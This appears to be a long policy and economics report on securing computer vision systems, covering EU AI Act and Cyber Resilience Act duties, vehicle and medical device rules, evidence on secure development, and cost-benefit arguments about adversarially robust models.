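- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, which Lewis Silkin, a law firm, calls stand-alone systems.
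- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products.

The high-risk uses in Annex III include identifying people remotely by their faces, sorting them into categories from biometric data and recognising their emotions. The list also covers some cameras that monitor students in exams or evaluate employees' behaviour. It excludes one-to-one face verification whose only purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, so a bank's selfie check is not high-risk on biometric grounds.

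For regulated products, the main questions are whether the AI is a safety component and whether the product needs an outside assessment. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety, such as a factory camera that rejects scratched phone cases. A camera that rejects cracked brake discs might qualify because those defects affect safety.

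| Vision system in the EU | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Other main security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that identifies faces remotely | Yes, from December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Bank's one-to-one face check | Not on biometric grounds | Banking rules |
| Software that reads medical scans | Usually, from August 2028 | Medical device law |
| Forklift's person detector | No | Machinery law, Cyber Resilience Act |
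| Car's sign-reading camera | No | UN Regulation 155 |
| Home security camera that detects people | No | Cyber Resilience Act |

#### Why the forklift camera falls outside Article 15

The forklift's person detector is a safety component by any ordinary reading, but the 2026 amendments moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Lewis Silkin writes that the Commission "may" do this, but the European Union text uses "shall". The new requirements must reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028.

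From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require control systems, where the risks call for it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The rule applies even if the third party has no access to a computer or network, so it could cover someone who gives a worker a patterned vest to fool the vision system.

The AI Act could still apply to the same camera if it were used differently. For example, if the operator used AI to score drivers' behaviour from the near-miss clips, that use could fall under Annex III.

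#### Systems already on the market

A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, provided that the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

A face-identification camera first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale in 2032 without having to meet Article 15. This gives developers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that would improve security. Developers retrain vision systems often, so it will matter a great deal whether a retrained model counts as a significant change.

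### The supporting cybersecurity standard is still unfinished

Most developers will rely on harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request, to decide what "appropriate" means. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. ETSI's EN 304 223 can help a developer prepare, but following it does not currently create this presumption under the AI Act.

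The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). At the time of that update, they had published only the quality management standard, and the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the draft's public comment period in Germany.

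The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is much closer to a full threat-modelling process than Article 15. A developer would:

1. Describe the system's purpose, surroundings and assets.
2. Identify its AI-specific weaknesses and the threats that could exploit them.
3. Decide which risks matter and which to accept.
4. Choose measures against each kind of attack.
5. Test the system, stating what the attacker is assumed to know.
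6. Document the threats, risks, measures and tests.

For a face-identification camera, someone should therefore be able to trace a threat such as patterned glasses from the analysis to a protection and then to a test. The draft also includes physical conditions in a system's environment, so developers would have to consider the scene in front of the camera.

Its definitions are less consistent. An "adversarial example" requires a small change to a normal input, which would exclude a large printed pattern. "Model evasion" has no such limit and should cover the pattern, so a developer who tested only small pixel changes would be ignoring the broader term.

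The draft covers only AI-specific security and leaves stolen passwords and unsigned updates to other standards. That division is sensible for standards writers, but a company that gives each document to a different team could recreate the gap between security and machine learning that interviewers found in industry. Under the draft, developers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another if they justify the change in the documentation. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it has little room for pass marks suited to different products.

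To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the formal vote on a draft standard if the consultation has a positive outcome. They plan to address the comments in the next version instead (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), so a reviewer who spotted a missing attack would have to wait for the second edition. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make this work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

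### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds for connected cameras

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a device or network, whether or not they are high-risk AI. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and use it from planning to maintenance. They must also protect access to the product, provide security updates and handle reported weaknesses. Since September 2026, they have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting.

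For the forklift, these duties would cover the shared service password and the unsigned update. They also extend to online services that a product needs, such as storage for a connected camera's recordings, an example given in the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The standard it announces was published on 18 November 2026 and contains general principles for a wide range of products. More than 30 standards are in preparation. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reports that ETSI began the approval process for 17 of them in August.

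The 2026 amendments confirm that a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. This saves developers from duplicating work, but they still have to address evasion attacks, because one of the conditions is that the manufacturer shows in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15.

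Without that link, the law's effect on evasion is less certain. A home security camera must have a risk assessment, but the introductory recital that mentions adversarial attacks does so only in connection with high-risk AI. A manufacturer could easily focus on passwords and updates and overlook evasion attacks, such as a jacket that hides a burglar from the person detector.

### Threat analysis for cars

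Among the makers of these vision systems, car makers have been required to analyse threats the longest. UN Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, then approval for each vehicle type. The manufacturer must identify the vehicle's critical elements, assess the risks and test whether its protections work.

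The regulation has an annex of threats that every manufacturer must consider, most of which concern servers, communications, updates and software. The entries closest to an attack that alters the scene in front of a camera cover interference with sensors and false signals, such as fake satellite navigation signals. The annex does not list stickers on road signs. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include stickers, but an engineer would have to identify that risk without the annex's help.

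Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to do this analysis. Engineers identify assets and threats, rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, trace possible attack paths, and judge how feasible each one is. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or keep the risk.

One of the standard's example methods for rating how feasible an attack is adds points for the effort it requires, so a higher total means a harder attack. The illustrative ratings below apply this method to two ways of making a sticker that hides a stop sign.

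| Factor | Designed on public detectors | Tuned on a purchased car |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 10 | 23 |
| Feasibility | High | Low |

The method rates the first attack as much more feasible. But such stickers seldom worked when Wang and colleagues tried them on real cars, though an attacker who tuned a sticker on the actual car would probably do better. The points measure effort rather than the chance of success, so engineers also need test results.

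The scores can also change suddenly. If somebody posts the finished sticker design online, the next attacker needs little time and no expertise, and the total could fall from 23 to 0. A manufacturer that accepted the risk because the sticker was hard to make would then have to reopen its analysis.

The AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, apply to cars only through vehicle law, because cars are in the same part of Annex I as machinery. When the Commission writes certain new vehicle rules, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Until it writes such rules for attacks through the scene, a manufacturer's duty to consider stickers depends mostly on the words "any other relevant risk".

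American advice is more specific. In its 2022 *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, the US road safety agency NHTSA recommends that manufacturers consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections by machine learning. But the advice is voluntary, and the United States does not apply UN Regulation 155. That regulation is binding in Europe but does not mention the sticker, so manufacturers may have no binding duty that specifically covers it in either market.

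### Threat analysis for medical devices

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company applying to sell such a device must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, a plan for dealing with weaknesses found later, and a list of the device's software components. The law does not mention threat modelling.

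The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends threat modelling in guidance that it finalised in 2023 and has since updated. Under the guidance, the threat model should cover the whole system, including its supply chain, updates and disposal, and manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The guidance isn't legally binding, but FDA reviewers use it to assess applications, and the agency's electronic form has a place for the threat model. An applicant without a threat model would need a convincing alternative.

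The assumption about the network suits software that reads medical scans. Few attackers could put a printed pattern inside a patient, but someone on the network might carry out an injection attack by changing the image file between the scanner and the software.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists data poisoning, model theft and model evasion among the threats to consider. The examples in ETSI's threat-modelling provision don't include evasion. The FDA draft doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks.

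The EU AI Act still applies directly to medical devices under Annex I, so Article 15 will cover many AI devices that need an outside assessment. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where equivalent medical rules can replace parts of the Act. It can allow this only if the overall level of protection stays the same.

### General advice in Britain and the United States

Outside regulated sectors, British and American rules on AI security are mostly advice. The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, asks developers and operators to analyse threats, but it is voluntary. It became the basis of ETSI's standard. British law does prohibit makers of consumer connected cameras from using universal default passwords, and requires them to publish a contact for security reports and the minimum period for updates. None of these duties requires a threat model.

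No general US federal law appears to require threat modelling for a commercial vision system, though CISA's secure-by-design guidance recommends it. NIST's AI Cyber Profile helps organisations apply a general security framework to AI. ETSI has mapped its own requirements to that profile, so a company that sells in both the US and Europe can reuse much of its analysis.

Vision teams may still have to adapt this advice considerably. The examples ETSI gives from its implementation guide include customer-service and hospital chatbots, a fraud detector and a law firm's language model, but no camera system.

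### Do the rules produce analysis or paperwork?

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and ETSI's standard is only a year old. There is some early evidence from cars and medical devices, but only from individual cases.

UN Regulation 155 has had effects beyond paperwork. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because the car's older electronics did not meet the regulation, but kept selling it elsewhere. This case concerns the car's electronics in general, so it doesn't show whether manufacturers now consider attacks on their cameras.

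A medical case shows how a company's documents can differ from its engineering. In 2025 Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle US government allegations that it had sold machines with security weaknesses, had not built adequate security into their design, and had falsely claimed that its software met cybersecurity standards. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. The period in question began in 2016, years before section 524B, so the case is better evidence of how unreliable companies' own statements can be than of how the current law works.

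Testing by an outsider can expose such statements, but its value depends on what the outsider chooses to test. Under UN Regulation 155, the approval authority or its technical service tests a sample of the manufacturer's protections, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. This checks known risks efficiently, but if the manufacturer never listed altered road signs, or rated them as low risk, the authority may approve the car without testing how it responds to them.

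## When is building security in from the start worth its cost?

A company that has met its legal duties still has to decide how much more to spend on security, and when. Advocates of building security in early say that waiting costs more. Critics reply that many companies would pay to prevent attacks that never come.

### The case for starting early

Some decisions are very expensive to reverse once a system is in use. Suppose a more powerful computer adds $150 to the price of each forklift during production, or $6,000 for forty trucks, while fitting one later costs $2,000 a truck, or $80,000. These figures are invented. If q is the probability that the operator will eventually need the extra power, buying it early is cheaper on average when

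6,000 < q × 80,000

or when q is above 7.5%. The team doesn't have to predict which attack will come. It only has to think there is more than about a one in thirteen chance that some future protection will need the computer.

A trained model is also harder to repair than ordinary code. A programmer can usually find, fix and test a faulty line in the code that compares detections with the warning zones, but nobody can identify the few weights that make a detector overlook a patterned vest. Retraining may fix that failure but change the detector's output on other pictures, so the developer has to repeat all the tests. Adding small adapters to a finished model can make it more resistant to known attacks, but a new attack may still succeed.

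The case for building security in early also depends on who bears the harm. A worker on foot did not choose the camera and probably can't refuse to work near it. If the developer waits for proof of an attack before protecting him, that proof may be his injury. Somebody can still speak up for him during design, when a second sensor is one of several options. After delivery, the sensor would have to be funded from next year's budget, alongside everything else.

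In *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL*, Microsoft (2010) also recommends setting security requirements during initial planning, because this disrupts schedules least. Microsoft acknowledges that fitting secure development into an existing process can be "costly if done improperly".

### Microsoft's falling vulnerability counts

The best-known evidence that such work is worthwhile comes from Microsoft. The company credits its Security Development Lifecycle with a 45% fall in vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and a 91% fall from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005, two versions of its database software. Computerworld reports similar counts for Windows, with 129 vulnerabilities in XP's first year and 66 in Vista's, a fall of 49%. Michael Howard, who described the Lifecycle with Lipner in 2005, notes that Vista was the larger program and so might have been expected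 to have more bugs. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, he credits the Lifecycle with the improvement.

The result depends heavily on the comparison. Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count* reports that Microsoft fixed 45 flaws in Vista and 56 in XP Service Pack 2 in 2007, a difference of only 20%. Service Pack 2 was a later version of XP that already included security improvements, and researchers examined both products in the same year.

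The SQL Server figure has a similar problem. Webb (2008), in *SQL Server Security Vulnerabilities*, reports a Microsoft analyst's finding that SQL Server 2005 had never had a security bulletin, while SQL Server 2000 had not had one since January 2004. The two versions therefore had identical records for more than two years after the newer one came out, and the 91% fall must come from the older version's early years. Microsoft later issued a *Security Bulletin* with fixes for vulnerabilities in both versions and in the even older SQL Server 7.0. Some of those flaws had probably been in the 2005 version from the start, but nobody had reported them.

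Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 raises doubts about the value of starting security work early. According to Microsoft, the product had 49 vulnerabilities in its first two and a half years, compared with 84 for its predecessor. That 42% fall is close to Vista's, yet the security work on Windows Server 2003 began after engineers had completed its functions. The products and periods differ too much for a fair comparison of early and late work, but a late start evidently didn't rule out a large improvement.

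These counts also don't show which part of the Lifecycle helped. Howard lists staff training, better compilers, banned functions, mandatory tools and several other changes, all made over the same few years. Threat modelling is only part of the sixteen mandatory activities in the 2010 guide. NCC Group's *Which database is more secure?*, an outside comparison of SQL Server with Oracle's database, also credits the Lifecycle. But it infers from Oracle's results that Oracle had no equivalent process, which assumes the link between process and results that the comparison would need to prove.

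The most convincing figures come from Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher who fuzz tested several versions of Office, feeding each one large numbers of malformed files to see what broke it. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* reports that he found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 and 7 potential ones in Office 2010, a fall of 94%. Running one test on every version avoids the problem that some products attract more attention than others. However, the Lifecycle itself includes fuzz testing, so Microsoft's developers had already been looking for the kind of flaw that Kaminsky's test finds.

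Vista also had a serious flaw in the code for animated cursors. Redmond Channel Partner's *Why Vista Was Vulnerable* (2007) traces it to code already in Windows 2000, before the Lifecycle existed. A vision developer who starts from public weights similarly inherits other people's old decisions.

All these figures are counts of reported software flaws, which Howard calls "the only concrete metric we have". Such counts would include an unsigned update on the forklift, but not normally a printed pattern that hides a worker from the detector, because the software still runs as written. Microsoft's record is therefore modest evidence for secure development in general and almost no evidence that it protects a detector against evasion.

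### Do late fixes cost many times more?

Advocates of early work often cite a rule that a mistake costs 10, 50 or 100 times more to fix late in a project than at the start. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this rule to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. Boehm's data came from large systems of the 1970s. One later report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the other entries were fictitious examples.

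Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. The table gives some of the medians.

| When the mistake arose | Minutes per defect at the earliest check | In integration testing | In system testing |
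|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 in unit testing. This threefold rise is far below the 37-fold to 250-fold increases in the older literature. But fix times varied so widely that the study could easily have missed a real doubling. For example, requirements mistakes took 2.5 times as long to fix in integration testing, yet the statistical test ranked the two times as equal.

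Older evidence is mixed too. Experts from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 to 1 for large projects, but didn't publish their data. NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center found that some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

The study has limits that matter for cameras. The data stop before delivery, so they exclude the cost of recalling a product or visiting a customer. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had already found steep increases before delivery. That is a fair answer to those studies, but it leaves the cost of a recall unknown. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and the median project had six people and lasted about two months. Only two projects were embedded systems (software inside a physical product). The researchers also did not separate serious defects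 from trivial ones.

They also allow an important exception for basic architecture. On an aircraft carrier, they suggest, a bad architectural decision may be too expensive to change, while a team can revise the radar displays or lift controls as it goes. Similarly, on a forklift, a missing radar or a brake that the vision software cannot control may be too expensive to fix later, while a team can still adjust a confidence threshold. A team that wants money for early security work would do better to price the few items that are hard to change than to quote a general multiplier.

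### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, agree that attacks on machine learning are possible, but they object to the usual remedy, a robust model, because it costs more to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They argue that most companies should maximise accuracy on those inputs and deal with attackers by other means.

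Their calculation starts with a normal model of accuracy A. A share p of all its inputs are attacks, and a robust model would be less accurate by z. If every mistake costs the same, whether an attacker causes it or not, the two models break even when

z = A × p

If the normal model is 95% accurate (A) and 1% of inputs are attacked (p), the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. This calculation favours the robust model by assuming that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model makes no more errors under attack than on ordinary inputs. Real robust models make many more errors under attack.

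The assumption of equal costs matters more. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, their starting equation gives

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

In the same example, the robust model could lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy if attacks cost ten times as much as ordinary mistakes, and 48 points if they cost a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues recognise that attacks can cost more, since a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake but not one that a criminal has already moved abroad.

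They also include the computation needed for training, citing an increase of 100 to more than 1,000 times. Other researchers' estimates are far lower, and a developer who adapts a published robust model needs even less computation. The extra mistakes in everyday use are harder to avoid than the extra computation.

#### Which attacks they consider realistic

Raff and colleagues sort attacks by type and by what the attacker knows, using their own judgement for an average company.

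| Attack | Attacker with little or partial knowledge | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Impractical |
| Model theft and extraction of training data | Solvable by other means | Impractical |
| Data poisoning | Unrealistic | Impractical |

They call full-knowledge attacks impractical because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. Their conclusion about poisoning looks too confident, since practitioners have reported sabotage by data labellers. They recommend cryptographically signing each picture and its label to reveal later tampering, but accept that a dishonest labeller could still sign a false label. Sending each picture to several labellers would help guard against this.

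Evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge is the only entry they rate as realistic, and it is the attack that cameras are most exposed to. Even against this attack, they prefer to start with defences outside the model. A company can restrict who may use the system, add simple rules written by people, or retrain every few months so that an attacker's work becomes outdated. Retraining is probably the weakest of these for a forklift, because a new detector trained on similar pictures may have the same weaknesses as the old one.

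Raff and colleagues describe a fraud against a Chinese government tax system. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass its face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The researchers would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. A face recognition model that resisted adversarial examples might have made no difference, because the criminals showed it realistic faces.

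They are less persuasive when they argue that a printed sticker worn on a hat to defeat face recognition would draw attention, so the wearer might be easier to catch. That holds if a guard is watching, but not for a forklift, where the detector has to trigger the brakes before anyone reviews the pictures.

#### Whom they exempt

Raff and colleagues make three exceptions, for which they consider robust models a primary concern:

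- governments and their suppliers, because hostile states can afford to try many methods at once
- banks and other targets that offer attackers a high reward
- commercially successful companies whose models go into other companies' products.

They also found robust models most useful when thieves have already stolen the data or model, or when customers receive the software and can take it apart, as happened with an antivirus product called Cylance. A competitor or criminal can buy a forklift and study its camera in the same way, so the camera's developer may fall under an exception even when a single warehouse doesn't. They add that every company should include robustness in its long-term plan, because attackers will turn to the model once other routes become harder.

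### Do real attackers use these methods?

Many research attacks depend on a model's gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched for attacks outside the laboratory in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers had known for decades. They conclude that attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security staff have given adversarial defences low priority.

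The choice of pages may have hidden some attacks, because a skilled attacker would try to make the detector confident that a fake page was genuine, and such a page would not appear among the uncertain ones. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

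This evidence comes from websites and email, where attackers are numerous and defenders collect samples every day. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks are not worthwhile for systems that detect network intrusions. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real attacks, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

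Attackers may also prefer simple methods against cameras. Covering a lens with tape is easier than computing a pattern to fool the model, and adversarial stickers from published research mostly failed when researchers tried them on production cars. But this argument depends on how difficult a sophisticated attack is. AI agents have made such attacks easier since 2022, and a published pattern could make them easier still.

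### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a warehouse estimates that it has a 2% chance each year of a successful attack on its forklift cameras, with a loss of $2 million. A robust model would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected saving is

(0.02 − 0.005) × $2,000,000 = $30,000 a year

The robust model is also one percentage point less accurate, so it makes 10,000 more mistakes over a million decisions a year. Each mistake costs $5, mostly from unnecessary slowdowns, for a total of $50,000 a year.

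The alternative is a procedural check, such as having a supervisor issue all high-visibility vests and inspect the lenses before each shift. Assume that this costs $10,000 a year and cuts the chance of an attack by the same amount.

| | Loss of $2 million | Loss of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from either protection | $30,000 | $75,000 |
| Net result of the robust model | −$20,000 | +$25,000 |
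| Net result of the check | +$20,000 | +$65,000 |

The robust model pays for itself once the loss reaches about $3.3 million, and the check does so at about $670,000. At $5 million both pay for themselves, but the check is $40,000 a year cheaper. The warehouse would gain nothing by having both, because once the check has reduced the chance of a loss to 0.5%, even a perfect model could save only another $25,000 a year, half its cost. Adding one would be justified only if the loss were above $10 million.

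The answer also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose an accident does $5 million of harm to a worker and his family, but the operator expects to pay only $2 million of it. The robust model then loses money for the operator but is worth its cost when everyone's losses are counted. This example puts in dollars the case for early protection on behalf of people who had no say.

However, a robust model can also harm the same people. The $5 figure is reasonable for a needless slowdown but absurdly low for a missed pedestrian. Adversarial training has made some pedestrian detectors miss more people when there is no attack. Such a detector would increase the worker's everyday risk to protect him from an attack that may never happen.

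### Where the two sides disagree

Advocates of early security work and their critics disagree mainly about robust models. Raff and colleagues call for a wider risk assessment before a company pays for robustness. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat modelling to cover the whole system and the cost of each attack and defence. In the worked example, threat modelling includes estimating the loss, thinking of the vest inspection and finding out whether the detector is easy to fool. A company learns through this work whether its situation resembles the $2 million case, the $5 million case or one of the exceptions.

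Timing also helps reconcile the two positions. Raff and colleagues suggest delaying robustness in some cases, and a developer can wait if the trucks accept signed updates and have spare computing power. If the trucks lack either, the developer may be unable to add robustness later.

#### Is threat modelling worth its own cost?

This agreement overlooks the cost of threat modelling itself. Four people who spend three days on it at $800 a day each cost the warehouse $9,600. If they discover the vest inspection, the first year's gain of $20,000 covers that expense. If the possible loss is only $200,000, neither protection is worth its cost, and the company has spent $9,600 to learn that it should add neither. Raff and colleagues recommend their detailed procedure, which starts with a catalogue of models and plausible attacks, only for the exceptional groups.

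A smaller company can start by spending an afternoon on a checklist, and go further only if it finds a threat that could cause serious harm. The developer has a much stronger reason to do the full analysis, because the same $9,600 comes to less than $20 per warehouse across 500 warehouses, and only the developer can still change the hardware.

A more serious difficulty is that attack rates are unknown. A real team would have little basis for the 2% in the example. If both protections still prevent three-quarters of attacks and the loss is $2 million, neither is worth its cost at a true rate of 0.5%, but both are at 5%. A team could therefore choose a rate that gives the answer its manager prefers, and the written analysis would still look credible.

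To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly attack rate is below 0.67%, the point below which the check costs more than it saves, a company would need about 450 warehouse-years without an attack. It would also need to be sure that any attack would have been noticed.

Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, in which people carefully label a sample of the system's inputs and look for attacks. Audits work well for problems like spam, where attacks are common. If auditors examine 3,000 of the warehouse's million decisions and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of decisions. There could still be up to 1,000 attacks a year, and one could be enough to injure somebody.

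A team that doesn't know how likely an attack is can calculate how likely it would have to be for each defence to be worth its cost. If an attack would cost $2 million, the check is worth buying if attacks are likelier than once in 150 years, and the robust model if they are likelier than once in 30. People who know the site may be able to judge whether a threat is more frequent than that, even if they can't estimate its rate. Drivers taping over the camera to earn a bonus would clearly exceed both rates. For a computed pattern on a vest, they may have no idea. The team can then choose the cheaper check, keep the means to install a better model, and record the attack rate at which it would switch.
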